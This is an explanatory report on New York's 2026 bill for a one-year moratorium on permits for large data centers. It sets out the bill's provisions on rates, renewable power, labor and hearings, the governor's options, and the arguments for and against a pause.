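# Arguments for and against New York's one-year data center moratorium bill

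## How the moratorium bill came about

On 4 June 2026 New York's Senate and Assembly both voted for a bill called the Responsible Data Center Development Act, numbered S10642 in the Senate and A11560 in the Assembly. The bill would bar the state's environmental agency from issuing permits to large new data centers for one year. It would also set lasting rules for the industry on electricity rates, renewable power, labor and payments to host communities. At the time of the vote, no American state had enacted a moratorium (a temporary legal halt) on data centers. Maine's legislature had passed one in April, but Gov. Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a narrower pause in July. The bill had not yet reached her on 2 December, as Dalban reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026).

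### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building that houses servers, storage systems, and the switches and routers that connect them. Services such as online payments, streaming and cloud computing depend on data centers, according to the law firm Cuddy & Feder. Casper's *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (2026) cites a directory count of 132 data centers already in New York, most of them in Manhattan and Buffalo. The dispute over the bill concerns few of them. In the release announcing the bill, the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill* (2026), its Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, acknowledged that most data centers do not strain the grid the way the very largest do.

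The largest data centers are called "hyperscale", and AI is the main reason developers now want so many of them. Training a large AI model takes many thousands of power-hungry chips, which engineers want close together because they constantly exchange data. Nearly all the electricity a site uses becomes heat, so the site also needs heavy cooling, often with water. There is no agreed threshold for hyperscale. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center in Albany, sets it at 5,000 servers, while the governor's office uses the word for sites of 50 megawatts or more. The bill has its own category, the "large data center", which the text published by the New York State Senate defines as one with a peak demand of at least 20 megawatts.

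A megawatt is a million watts, and here it measures the most power a site draws at any one moment. Assemblymember Anna Kelles, an Ithaca Democrat, wrote in a New York State Assembly newsletter (2026) that data center proposals waiting to connect to the state's grid totaled more than 12 gigawatts (12,000 megawatts), almost double what all New York households use together. If that is right, the state's seven to eight million households average a little over 6 gigawatts in total, or roughly 0.8 kilowatts each. One megawatt would then cover about 1,200 homes, and a data center at the bill's 20-megawatt threshold would draw as much power as about 24,000 homes.

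That conversion somewhat overstates the data centers' consumption because it compares their peak demand with households' average. Data centers run day and night, but not always at full power. Kelles's total also includes every project that has asked for a connection, and developers will never build many of those. In its June survey of New York proposals, the Rockefeller Institute found 180 megawatts planned at a former convent in Albany, 200 at the old Remington Arms site in Ilion, and 300 each in Tonawanda and Lysander. Near Massena, in St. Lawrence County, a developer has proposed 635 megawatts across three buildings, with 316 diesel generators. By the same rough conversion, that equals the demand of three quarters of a million homes, in a county of little more than 100,000 people. The smallest of these projects is nine times the bill's threshold.

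### Who decides on a data center

A developer needs approval from the town or city where the site is, and then has to deal with several other public bodies. The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) issues the state's environmental permits, such as those for air pollution from generators or for taking large amounts of water. The bill would halt only DEC's permits, not those of other agencies.

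The Public Service Commission, staffed by the Department of Public Service, approves the rates that utilities charge. In February, at Hochul's direction, the commission opened a proceeding on how very large power users should connect to the grid and what they should pay. Assemblyman Scott Gray, a Republican critic of the bill, pointed this out in the New York State Assembly's *Assemblyman Gray Calls on the Governor to Veto A11560*.

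The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power market. It also keeps the interconnection queue, the list of projects that have asked to connect to the grid. By early June, a backlog in the queue had put the Tonawanda application on hold.

Industrial development agencies are local public bodies that can grant tax breaks to attract business. They have no authority over the grid or pollution, but their tax breaks can strongly influence where a developer builds.

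### From three years to one

The push for a moratorium started outside the Legislature. In December 2025 more than 50 New York groups, coordinated by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, called for a complete stop to approving and building data centers. On 6 February 2026 Sen. Liz Krueger and Kelles introduced a moratorium bill, S9144, with Gonzalez as a leading co-sponsor. Food & Water Watch's announcement, *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026), described a three-year pause.

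The proposed moratorium would have lasted at least three years. According to DLA Piper's *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026), neither the state nor any local government could have issued any permit to a data center of 20 megawatts or more until at least 90 days after DEC had finished new regulations and the Public Service Commission had acted to keep data centers from raising other customers' rates. DEC could not have issued its final regulations, nor the commission its final orders, until three years after the law took effect. The moratorium would also have applied to projects already under construction if they still needed another permit.

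Hochul had never asked for anything like a moratorium. In her State of the State address in January, she said data center developers should "pay their fair share for the power they use", S&P Global reported. That would still allow them to build as many data centers as the grid can carry. By late May she was resisting the idea more openly. She believed municipalities should decide, according to an E&E News report cited in Dalban's *New York state gets one step closer to a data center moratorium* (2026).

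Some municipalities were already acting. On 7 May the town board of Lysander, near Syracuse, unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium at a meeting that more than 350 residents attended. Six days later advocates rallied at the Capitol in Albany, and more lawmakers signed on to the statewide bill, as King reported in *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). Hochul was running for re-election in November.

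Budget negotiations ran long that spring and, by Kelles's account, left lawmakers about a week for everything else, so they combined several data center bills into one instead of moving them separately. Kelles counted five Assembly bills in the package, including her own moratorium and Assemblymember Didi Barrett's measure on who pays for grid costs. Gonzalez listed six Senate bills, including one on water use and another on modernizing the grid. Kelles added that the labor rules did not seem to come from any of the Assembly bills.

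Gonzalez and Barrett introduced the combined bill late on Monday, 1 June, with Krueger and Kelles as co-sponsors. Gonzalez chaired the Senate Internet and Technology Committee and Barrett chaired the Assembly Energy Committee, the two committees that mattered most for the bill. Food & Water Watch's release that day, *NY State Legislators and Advocates Demand AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), still backed the three-year version. The next day Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the new bill a compromise with advocates who had wanted three years and said the Assembly would pass it.

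The February bill would have frozen both state and local permits for three years. The June bill, formally a new bill, freezes only DEC permits, for one year, and exempts any project that starts construction before the law takes effect. The Rockefeller Institute describes the outcome as the February bill with three years cut to one, which leaves out the advocates' other concessions.

Hochul declined to take a position before the vote. At an event in Brooklyn on 3 June she said she would look at the one-year moratorium while "knowing that the status quo can't continue".

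### The vote on 4 June

The bill came up on the last scheduled day of the session. The Assembly passed it first, 102 to 39. The Senate then set aside its own copy and took up the Assembly's, as LegiScan's *NY S10642* (2026) records. This is routine in Albany, where both houses must pass the same bill, and it is why the measure now usually goes by its Assembly number.

Accounts of the Senate vote differ by one senator. Newsday and a lobbying firm's review of the session, O'Donnell & Associates' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026), reported 44 to 16. The trade publication TechInformed reported 43 to 17, which matches the roll call on a bill-tracking page, PRIA's *Enacts the responsible data center development act*. The copied roll call is probably better evidence than a count reported on the night of the vote, but only slightly, because PRIA's page labels the tally a House vote.

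Newsday described both votes as largely along party lines. The New York Public Interest Research Group, which supports the bill, said it had bipartisan support (NYPIRG, 2026). Both descriptions can be true, since one Republican, Anil Beephan Jr., was among the Assembly co-sponsors, though "bipartisan" suggests broader Republican support than that.

The bill's supporters are mostly environmental and consumer groups. They include Food & Water Watch, NYPIRG, the environmental law organization Earthjustice and the climate coalition NY Renews, and Gonzalez's office counted more than 60 memos of support. The opponents are less often allied with each other. Building and construction unions, which often side with Democrats, tried to block the bill at the last minute, and most Republican legislators voted against it. The Digital Power Network, a coalition of bitcoin miners and digital infrastructure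 companies, and Mark Masse, who heads the economic development agency of Genesee County in western New York, also lobbied against it. After the vote, Gray and three other members of the Assembly wrote to Hochul asking her to veto the bill.

### What the governor can do with it

After a bill passes in New York, the Legislature has to deliver it to the governor, and by custom legislative leaders and the governor's staff spread deliveries over the rest of the year. Lawmakers passed more than 750 bills in the 2026 session. In early September, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) put the moratorium bill at the top of those still waiting. Once a bill arrives, the state constitution gives the governor ten days to act, not counting Sundays, or thirty days if the Legislature has adjourned for good.

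If Hochul signs the bill, it takes effect immediately and the one-year halt starts that day. If the bill reaches her late, the moratorium therefore starts later but is no shorter. The delay also gives developers more time to avoid the moratorium by breaking ground, at least where Hochul's own order does not already block them.

If she vetoes the bill, the Legislature can override her with the votes of two thirds of all the members elected to each house, which is 100 in the Assembly and 42 in the Senate. The bill got at least that many votes in each house in June, whichever Senate count is correct. But the Legislature rarely overrides a governor, and Democrats who voted for the bill alongside their leaders in June might well be unwilling to vote against a governor of their own party in December.

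The governor could also do nothing. While the Legislature is still formally in session, a bill becomes law without her signature after ten days. After final adjournment, an unsigned bill dies.

A governor who would accept a bill with changes can also negotiate a "chapter amendment," a second bill that changes the first. The name comes from New York's practice of numbering each new law as a chapter of that year's laws. The governor's staff and the sponsors agree on the changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the Legislature passes the amendment, usually early in the next session. Chapter amendments can make small corrections or remove much of what a bill was meant to do. O'Donnell & Associates expected such negotiations over another bill from the same session, including a possible exemption for financial services. For the moratorium bill, the most obvious subject of negotiation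 is the size threshold, which is 20 megawatts in the bill and 50 in the governor's own order.

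## What the bill would require

A data center's duties under the bill depend on whether its peak demand reaches 1, 5 or 20 megawatts. The one-year pause applies only to data centers at or above 20 megawatts. Nearly all the other provisions are permanent, and some would apply to data centers that have been running for years. Several published summaries of the bill get details wrong, including one from its sponsor.

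### What counts as a data center

The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) defines a data center as a facility that takes electricity, gas or water from a utility or municipality and has a peak demand of at least 1 megawatt for computing, data processing, web hosting, streaming support or related services. Applying for utility service is enough to meet the first requirement, so the definition can cover a project that hasn't been built. A site that generates all its own electricity still counts if it buys gas or water. A bank's own server hall also counts, and bitcoin mining probably does, although the bill doesn't mention it.

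The bill would count buildings under common ownership or control at the same site as one facility, so a developer could not avoid the rules by dividing a campus into small buildings. The three buildings proposed near Massena would count as a single 635-megawatt data center.

The definition excludes research facilities that a public research institution owns or controls. City Journal, a magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, objects that lawmakers used this exclusion to exempt the state's own Empire AI project, a shared computing center for universities, from the moratorium. But at 15 megawatts, the size City Journal reports, the project would be too small for the moratorium to cover anyway. If Empire AI qualifies for the exclusion, the effect is to exempt it from the efficiency goals and the renewable power and labor rules.

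### The one-year pause

For a year after the law takes effect, DEC could not give a large data center a permit, a license or any other approval. Few projects of this size could be built without DEC's approval. A data center would need an air permit for its generators and, like almost any building site that disturbs an acre or more of soil, DEC's authorization for stormwater runoff.

DEC could still renew, modify or reissue an approval it had already granted. A separate exemption covers projects that start construction by the day the law takes effect, so DEC could issue a new air permit to a developer who had broken ground by then but still lacked one. In *New York State Legislature Passes Bill to Examine Data Center Impacts*, Hirschfeld (2026) treats the two exemptions as one, as if projects under construction could proceed only because DEC may renew old permits. The bill does not define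 the start of construction, so DEC and perhaps a court would have to decide whether clearing trees is enough or whether a developer must have poured a foundation.

The moratorium binds only DEC, so a town board could still rezone farmland for a data center and a planning board could approve the site plan. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* notes that other state and federal approvals could also go ahead. The bill stops DEC from issuing approvals but not from reviewing applications, so a well-prepared developer could have everything else ready when the year ends.

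### Hearings and the statewide report

At least three months before DEC approves a large data center, the developer would have to hold an in-person public hearing in one of the communities that would host the data center. Residents would get 30 days' notice of the hearing. The notice would have to give the data center's exact location, its expected energy and water use, its effects on wastewater, and every state or local incentive the developer has won or applied for. The developer would pay for the hearing and the notice, including the agencies' costs.

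The notice may well be more useful to residents than the hearing. Dalban reported in June that developers have been extremely reluctant to disclose their energy and water use, and that some have had local officials sign non-disclosure agreements.

The three-month wait between hearing and permit need not prolong the slowdown, although City Journal counts it as helping to stretch the slowdown past a year. A developer could hold the hearing in the ninth month of the pause and get a permit as soon as the pause ends, provided that DEC and the Public Service Commission have by then decided how the hearings should work, which the bill leaves to them. The exemptions from the pause do not extend to the hearing rule. Read literally, the bill would still require a developer who broke ground early enough to escape the moratorium to hold a hearing and wait three months before getting another DEC permit.

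DEC would also have to write an environmental impact report on data centers across the state within 18 months, though no permit would formally have to wait for it. The report would cover all existing and proposed data centers of 1 megawatt or more, although Assemblymember Kelles, in her New York State Assembly newsletter, calls it a study of large data centers. DEC would have to report the temperature of the water that data centers take in and discharge, the loss of prime farmland, the volume of electronic waste, noise levels at regular intervals from each property line out to half a mile, and the effects on disadvantaged communities and Indigenous nations within ten miles. The public would have at least 120 days to comment on a draft, with hearings in at least five regions, and the final report would have to recommend new laws and regulations.

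The required contents cover costs more than benefits. DEC would have to add up the tax breaks and other public money that data centers receive, but not the taxes they pay or the people they employ. It could include those, since the list is a minimum. City Journal argues that the state should have counted the subsidies first. The bill requires that count, but only after the pause has begun.

The bill requires DEC to report each existing data center's greenhouse gas emissions but does not expressly require operators to provide the data. DEC would have to rely on its existing powers or on cooperation, so the data may be difficult to get.

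### Separate rates for electricity, gas and water

The Public Service Commission would have to make utilities put large data centers in a separate service classification, a group of customers who pay under one set of rates. Electricity, gas and water would each have their own classification, and the rule would cover municipal systems as well as private utilities. The classifications would apply to both existing and new large data centers.

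These customers, as a class, would then have to pay the costs of serving them, including new equipment, operating costs, the utility's return on its investment, and the regulators' expenses in running the scheme. The commission would also create a yearly adjustment so that large data centers pay for any increase in energy or water prices that they cause. The protection for household bills would depend on how well the commission can trace price increases to the data centers.

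The bill would allow, but not require, the Department of Public Service to demand a bond, a letter of credit or another financial guarantee from a large data center, in case a utility builds for a customer that never arrives. The commission could not approve any utility's request to change its rates unless the request included the new classification, and the new rates would have to be fully in place by June 2030.

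### Efficiency goals and renewable power

Within a year of the law taking effect, the state's energy research authority, NYSERDA, would work with the Public Service Commission, NYISO and the state's climate council to set efficiency goals for data centers. The goals would have to cover waste heat reuse and be consistent with New York's 2019 climate law, and they would apply to data centers of 1 megawatt or more. The New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill to Address Sustainability, Energy* (2026), the sponsor's release, gives the threshold as 5 megawatts, and Kelles's newsletter mentions only large data centers.

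Existing operators would have two years to comply. It is not clear what complying with a goal means, and the bill sets no penalty for missing one.

The renewable power rules would apply to data centers of 5 megawatts or more. Starting in 2030, at least a third of their electricity would have to come from renewable sources, rising to two thirds in 2035 and 90 percent in 2040, with an independent check every year. Cuddy & Feder mistakenly give 2032 as the first year. Existing data centers would have to meet the same shares as new ones, as Barclay Damon's *New York Establishes First-in-the-Nation Statewide Moratorium on Data Center Permits* (2026) correctly states.

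An operator could meet these shares by contract, for instance with a wind farm at the other end of the state. Greenberg Traurig points out that the bill does not settle whether an operator could instead buy renewable energy credits, certificates that a generator can sell separately from the power itself. These credits can be much cheaper than a long-term contract that gets a new wind farm built. The commission decides what proof is acceptable, so it would presumably decide this too.

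A separate rule would require every data center of 5 megawatts or more to get as much of its energy from its own on-site renewable sources as is "technologically, environmentally, and practically feasible". The rule sets no minimum share and does not stop anyone from using the grid, and operators could meet the statewide percentages entirely by contract. City Journal misreads it in concluding that data centers would have to rely on wind and solar, presumably with expensive batteries, and could pay generators elsewhere only where that proved impossible.

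The rule might demand little. For example, a data center with a peak demand of 30 megawatts and 30 acres to spare could fit about 5 megawatts of solar panels, since a solar farm needs about six acres per megawatt. In New York's climate, those panels would produce perhaps 15 percent of their rated output over a year, or 0.75 megawatts on average, which is 2.5 percent of the data center's peak demand. The industry still has reason to dislike the rule, because "practically feasible" is vague and operators would have to defend their reading of it every year. Unlike the percentages, the rule also has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the law took effect.

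### Host communities, wages and steel

A new large data center, or an existing one that adds 20 megawatts or more, would have to pay for a program of benefits in its host community, the city, town or village where it stands. The money would go to heat pumps, solar panels and batteries for residents, and to local infrastructure such as broadband and drinking water systems. The Public Service Commission would decide how much each data center owes after hearing from residents and considering how the data center's demand compares with the community's. The bill gives no dollar figure. The Long Island Power Authority would run a parallel program in its territory.

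Some of these benefits limit the harm that the data center itself does. Reducing its noise and pollution counts as community infrastructure, so part of a town's program could go toward quieter fans. The water rule is stricter, requiring the data center to pay for all appropriate measures to "fully prevent" water shortages, added water pollution and strain on local sewage systems. The bill suggests closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water, as one such measure.

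The labor rules would apply to building or expanding data centers of 5 megawatts or more. Builders would have to pay prevailing wages, which are the hourly pay and benefits New York requires on public works and usually follow local union contracts. They would also have to use iron and steel made in the United States and registered apprenticeships, or workforce training in trades without them. Cleaners, guards and other building service workers would also get prevailing wages.

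Builders would have to pay the prevailing wage unless the project had an agreement with construction unions, so a non-union contractor could do the work at the prevailing rate. City Journal wrongly reports that builders would have to sign such agreements, which would shut out almost 80 percent of the state's construction workers. The apprenticeship rule would probably still favor union contractors, since unions help run many of the registered programs.

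The bill's critics disagree about its lasting rules. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, told Dalban that he opposed the 12-month pause because it would eliminate construction jobs, but did not oppose anything else in the bill. Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State rejected the whole package as "expansive and unworkable mandates".

### Three data centers under the bill

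Take three new data centers, of 4, 10 and 30 megawatts, none of which has started construction when the law takes effect.

| Rule | 4 MW | 10 MW | 30 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in DEC's statewide report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Efficiency goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renewable shares from 2030 | No | Yes | Yes |
| On-site renewable power as feasible | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prevailing wages, apprenticeships, US-made iron and steel | No | Yes | Yes |
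| One-year halt on DEC permits | No | No | Yes |
| Public hearing before a DEC permit | No | No | Yes |
| Separate electricity, gas and water rates | No | No | Yes |
| Host-community program | No | No | Yes |

The law would have little effect on the 4-megawatt data center until NYSERDA published its goals. The 10-megawatt one could get its DEC permits during the pause, but it would cost more to build and would need renewable power. If it averaged 70 percent of its peak load, it would use about 61,000 megawatt-hours a year. About 20,000 of those would have to come from renewable sources starting in 2030, rising to 41,000 in 2035 and 55,000 in 2040. The 30-megawatt data center would need three times as much renewable power, and its owner could not get a DEC permit for a year.

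Facilities that grow are harder to classify. Suppose the 10-megawatt data center later adds 12 megawatts. At 22 megawatts, it would be a large data center and belong in the separate rate classification. But it arguably would not be a new large data center, and it would not have added 20 megawatts to an existing large one, so it might have no obligations to its host community. A developer might therefore avoid those obligations by building in stages.

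### The dispute over the 20-megawatt threshold

Cuddy & Feder object that the bill covers far more than the giant AI sites in the news. Those sites typically draw 100 megawatts or more, but the bill's 20-megawatt threshold also includes mid-sized data centers serving every kind of industry. The American Fintech Council (2026), whose members use data centers for fraud detection and loan decisions, asked Hochul for a veto and a more targeted approach. DataBank, which rents out data center space, had already signed the Capital Region Chamber (2026) memo against the February bill, which used the same threshold.

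City Journal makes a similar complaint on behalf of "edge" facilities, smaller data centers that sit close to their users to reduce delay. It contrasts them with AI sites that could each use more power than the state's four remaining commercial nuclear reactors produce. The contrast is fair, but edge facilities are usually well under 20 megawatts, so the pause would not apply to most of them. The rules that start at 5 megawatts could still make them more expensive.

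The bill's supporters have themselves blurred the distinction between hyperscale facilities and other large data centers. Kelles's newsletter describes the pause on data centers of 20 megawatts and up as time to think before approving "additional hyperscale facilities", but most people would not use that term for a 30-megawatt building full of bank servers.

Such a building might also have to share costs with much larger data centers. The bill keeps the costs of serving large data centers within their classification but does not require each one to pay only its own. Unless the commission sets different charges within the classification, the bank's data center could pay part of the cost of a substation for a 300-megawatt AI campus. The requirement that rates be "just and reasonable" allows the commission to prevent this, but the bill does not guarantee that it will.

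Supporters answer that the grid has to carry the total load, whatever the size of each project. Ten 30-megawatt data centers draw as much power as one 300-megawatt data center. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counts 28 large data centers in NYISO's queue, totaling 9,682 megawatts. The queue of large power users grew from six projects and about 1,045 megawatts in 2022 to 48 projects and about 12,000 megawatts at the end of 2025, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

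These figures are a good reason to worry about total demand, but a poor reason to set the threshold at 20 megawatts. Gonzalez's 28 projects average about 346 megawatts each, and it would take more than 320 data centers of 30 megawatts to match their combined demand. Even if 27 of the 28 were under 50 megawatts, which is very unlikely, those 27 would account for less than a seventh of the total. The governor's 50-megawatt threshold would therefore cover nearly all the power that developers have requested in this queue. However, mid-sized data centers that connect to a local utility's lower-voltage lines may not appear in NYISO's queue, so their share of demand could be larger than it looks.

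A better argument for the lower threshold is that it would be harder to avoid. A developer planning 60 megawatts might trim the project to 49 to get under a threshold of 50, but cutting it to 19 would mean a different project altogether. Another is that a data center's effects are partly local. Thirty megawatts adds little to the state's demand, but by the rough conversion of 1,200 homes per megawatt it equals the demand of about 36,000 homes, which can be far more than a small town's substation was built to serve. The town would also have to live with the generators and the trucks.

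The local argument supports applying the hearings, the separate rates and the host-community program at 20 megawatts. It gives much weaker support to a statewide halt, which supporters justify mainly by the strain on the whole grid. The bill uses one definition of a large data center for all of these, but lawmakers could raise the threshold for the pause and keep it at 20 megawatts for the lasting rules. According to Greenberg Traurig, Gonzalez said during the Senate debate that she expected chapter amendments.

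## The case for buying time: Garofalo and Adelson's essay

Pat Garofalo writes *Boondoggle*, a newsletter about how, in his view, corporations take advantage of states and cities. He has long worked on state and local policy at the American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group in Washington. Soon after the New York vote, he and Maxine Adelson, an intern at the group, published *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy* (2026), in which they argue for a pause because it can buy time.

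Garofalo and Adelson think a data center could do a community more good than harm if its operator paid for the damage it caused, household bills did not rise, tax breaks did not cancel out the revenue, and the community had some protection in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. They object that governments are approving data centers before working out such terms.

### The argument

Garofalo and Adelson argue that the public and its officials must decide whether data centers should keep getting tax breaks and other subsidies, how operators should pay for the power and water systems they need, and what public process should govern where data centers go. They think officials cannot decide these things well while developers keep proposing projects and governments keep approving them under a jumble of procedures. They add that the technology is changing quickly and that the industry's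 forecasts of how many data centers it needs are probably inflated. They conclude that a moratorium makes sense because the industry has not offered adequate protections or answers.

NYPIRG supported the bill for much the same reason, saying it was "prudent to pause to assess what's at stake". Assemblymember Kelles, whom Garofalo and Adelson quote, said that decisions made now could affect utility bills, water and the grid for decades.

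The argument depends heavily on Kelles's point. Governments often write rules for industries that are still growing, and no city stops restaurants from opening while it revises the health code. A halt is easier to defend if better rules can't later be applied to projects approved under bad ones. That is much truer of some of the three decisions than of others.

Location is the hardest decision to undo. Once a developer has built a data center on farmland beside a row of houses, it will stay there regardless of any later hearing. Subsidies are also hard to undo, because tax deals often run for ten years or more and a government cannot simply cancel one it has signed. But a state can stop granting subsidies without stopping construction. Garofalo and Adelson themselves report that Ohio, Oregon and Arizona have paused some of their data center tax breaks while letting new projects go ahead.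 New York's bill instead halts state permits and leaves industrial development agencies free to sign tax deals.

Rates are the easiest to fix later. The Public Service Commission can change what an existing customer pays, and the bill's new rates would apply to large data centers already in operation. The commission also began work on the problem in February, without a moratorium, by issuing its *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026). In July New Jersey passed a law creating a separate rate-setting process for data centers, and New York advocates urged Hochul to follow that example in readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026).

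In *The State Legislature's Pause and Pressure on Data Center Development*, Cuddy and Feder ask whether the state could achieve most of the bill's goals administratively, without a moratorium. It probably could achieve the goals for rates. The main exception is money a utility spends on a data center that never opens or soon closes, because no customer is left to charge.

### Fear and facts

Opponents of moratoriums often say that the public has its facts wrong, and Garofalo and Adelson give several examples. In Nashville, a data center attorney accused residents of acting on "fear, not facts". In North Carolina, two Republican state representatives wrote that worries about water and the grid were out of date because the technology had changed. The mayor of St. Charles, Missouri, called a moratorium there "overly reactive".

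A harsher version appeared on the day of the New York vote. The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026) described a "moral panic" and compared today's opponents to the Clamshell Alliance, which campaigned in the 1970s against the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire.

Garofalo and Adelson call the charge that residents are acting out of fear an insult, but they also think it supports a moratorium. If residents are wrong about data centers, a pause gives the industry time to correct them. Developers have instead relied on nondisclosure agreements and secret meetings, which Garofalo and Adelson take as a sign that the companies cannot explain the benefits well. That inference is too quick, because a company may also want to hide its plans from competitors or from landowners who would raise their prices. Still, it is hard to blame residents for lacking facts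 that developers keep from them.

Researchers lack many of the same facts. Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell M. West of the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, report in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) that estimates of data centers' effects vary greatly because analysts cannot see the companies' own data. In Memphis, where residents feared pollution from the turbines at a data center owned by the AI company xAI, a community organization began its own air monitoring. Turner Lee and West also reject the suggestion that Chinese propaganda explains opposition to data centers, which they consider genuine.

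Opposition to data centers is broad. In a July Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community, with Republicans, Democrats and independents in agreement, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). By August, in most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause construction, as Aton reported in *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

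None of this makes the opponents right. The North Carolina lawmakers have a point about water, since newer closed-loop cooling systems evaporate much less of it. But these systems often use more electricity, and a 300-megawatt campus is still a large load on the grid even with better cooling.

The Seabrook comparison only partly supports the Examiner's case. The Clamshell Alliance called nuclear plants "wasteful" and an "economic catastrophe". Seabrook's lead owner went bankrupt in 1988, after one reactor cost several times what the company planned to spend on two, and its customers paid part of the bill through higher rates. The reactor has since produced low-carbon electricity for decades. The protesters were arguably wrong about the plant's value but largely right about its cost, and who pays is also central to the data center dispute.

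Garofalo and Adelson's reply also has a weakness, which is that a year of better information might not change some opponents' minds. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, attribute the opposition more to resource use, quality of life and AI itself than to electricity costs alone. Someone who dislikes AI, or doesn't want a humming building behind the house, may already know the facts.

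### Who gets to decide

Garofalo and Adelson see the main question as who decides what AI and its infrastructure mean for local communities. They mention the usual warnings about lost jobs and investment but consider them secondary. They argue that a community that has had no say in a project has a grievance even if the project turns out well.

The bill only partly addresses this grievance. Residents near a large data center would get a detailed notice and a public hearing, but no vote, and DEC could approve the permit over their objections. Towns would keep the zoning powers they already have. During the pause, the state would overrule any town that wanted a large data center.

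Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) adds an objection from the left. It calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut that will not produce democratic control over how AI develops. The article criticizes a federal bill by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt large AI data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The objection is weaker against New York's bill, which regulates electricity, water, wages and hearings, all ordinary business for a state legislature. But it does apply to Garofalo and Adelson's question, which is about the technology as well as the buildings, because the bill would give New Yorkers almost no new say over AI.

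Supporters of the bill also disagree about what remains to be decided. Eric Weltman, an organizer at Food & Water Watch, said on 1 June that "we know enough about data centers" to be certain that their unfettered expansion is a grave threat. The next day, in *One-Year Data Center Moratorium is Prudent Response to AI Industry Assault* (2026), the group described the issue as "a question of if – not how" the industry can ever operate responsibly. Someone who holds that view has little need for a year of study and would value the pause mainly because the state would approve fewer data centers during it.

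Developers can therefore reasonably worry that a pause is the first step toward a ban. In Groton, Connecticut, a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet led to a ban on those over 12,500, according to *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. But the ban's size limit was two and a half times the moratorium's, which suggests that the town used the year to make a decision.

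### The bill's deadlines

Garofalo and Adelson write that the bill would have regulators create new power and water rates during the one-year pause. That work would begin during the pause, but the bill does not require it to be finished by the time permits resume. Readers of the essay could easily conclude that it does.

Suppose Hochul signs the bill on 20 December 2026. It would take effect that day, and the text published by the New York State Senate would then set these outer limits:

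| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2026 | The law takes effect and the pause begins |
| 20 March 2027 | The Public Service Commission opens its proceeding on the host-community program |
| 20 December 2027 | The pause ends; efficiency goals are due |
| 21 February 2028 | DEC posts its draft report, leaving 120 days for comment |
| 20 June 2028 | DEC's final report is due |
| 1 June 2030 | The new rates are fully in force |

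DEC could resume issuing permits six months before its final report was due and nearly two and a half years before the last of the new rates were due. It might not have published a draft of the report when permitting resumed. The host-community program has a deadline for starting but none for finishing.

Suppose a developer applies to DEC early in 2027 for a permit to build a 100-megawatt data center. DEC can review the application during the pause, and the developer holds the required hearing in mid-September. DEC issues the permit a few days before Christmas, and construction starts in April 2028. Residents may have seen a draft of the statewide report by then, but DEC still has two months to finish it.

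If DEC takes all of that time, it will release the final report about two weeks after the Legislature usually leaves Albany for the year. Unless lawmakers return early, they can't take up any new law DEC recommends until January 2029, more than a year after the developer got the permit.

DEC could finish sooner. To publish the final report by the end of the pause, it would have to post the draft by 22 August 2027, and realistically some weeks earlier to leave time to read the comments and revise. That leaves about eight months to gather figures on power, water, noise and waste from every data center of 1 megawatt or more, and operators have no clear duty to provide them. DEC could borrow from the separate environmental review that Hochul's July order started through the Public Service Commission, but the commission took two months just to publish a draft scope, the plan for what that review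 will study.

Lawmakers could also extend the pause, but only the 2027 session would fall entirely within it, and DEC might have published nothing by the time that session ended in June. If lawmakers waited until January 2028, the pause would already have lapsed, and DEC could issue permits until a new law took effect.

The late date for the new rates matters less than it seems, because a large data center often takes about two years to build. One started in April 2028 might not draw much power until 2030, around the time the new rates must be in force. Some utilities would have those rates much earlier, because the commission could not approve any rate change without them. Many New York utilities operate under three-year rate plans, which probably explains why the bill allows so much time. The greater risk comes during construction, because a utility may already be paying for lines and substations,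 and the bill leaves financial guarantees optional.

The hearing requirement has no end date, so residents would still get notices and hearings after the pause. Of the three decisions Garofalo and Adelson want time for, the bill itself would change the siting process the most by the time permits resumed. It requires disclosure of subsidies in the hearing notices and in DEC's report but doesn't limit them.

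A one-year moratorium is long by local standards. AI Now recommends at least 180 days, and the town of Lysander chose six months. But a town may only need to rewrite its zoning code, while New York would have to study the whole industry and change the rates of every utility it regulates.

The February version of the bill dealt with this problem by keeping the pause in place until the new regulations and rate orders were finished. Lawmakers later removed that condition and cut the pause from three years to one. Garofalo and Adelson mention the cut but do not consider how it affects their argument.

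Other governments have kept that link. In August, Gov. Greg Abbott of Texas told regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centers until a state audit is finished, as Truth on the Market reported. AEP Ohio, a utility, stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in 2023. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* cites this as a strong example of a pause. It lasted more than two years, until Ohio regulators approved the utility's special terms for data centers in July 2025.

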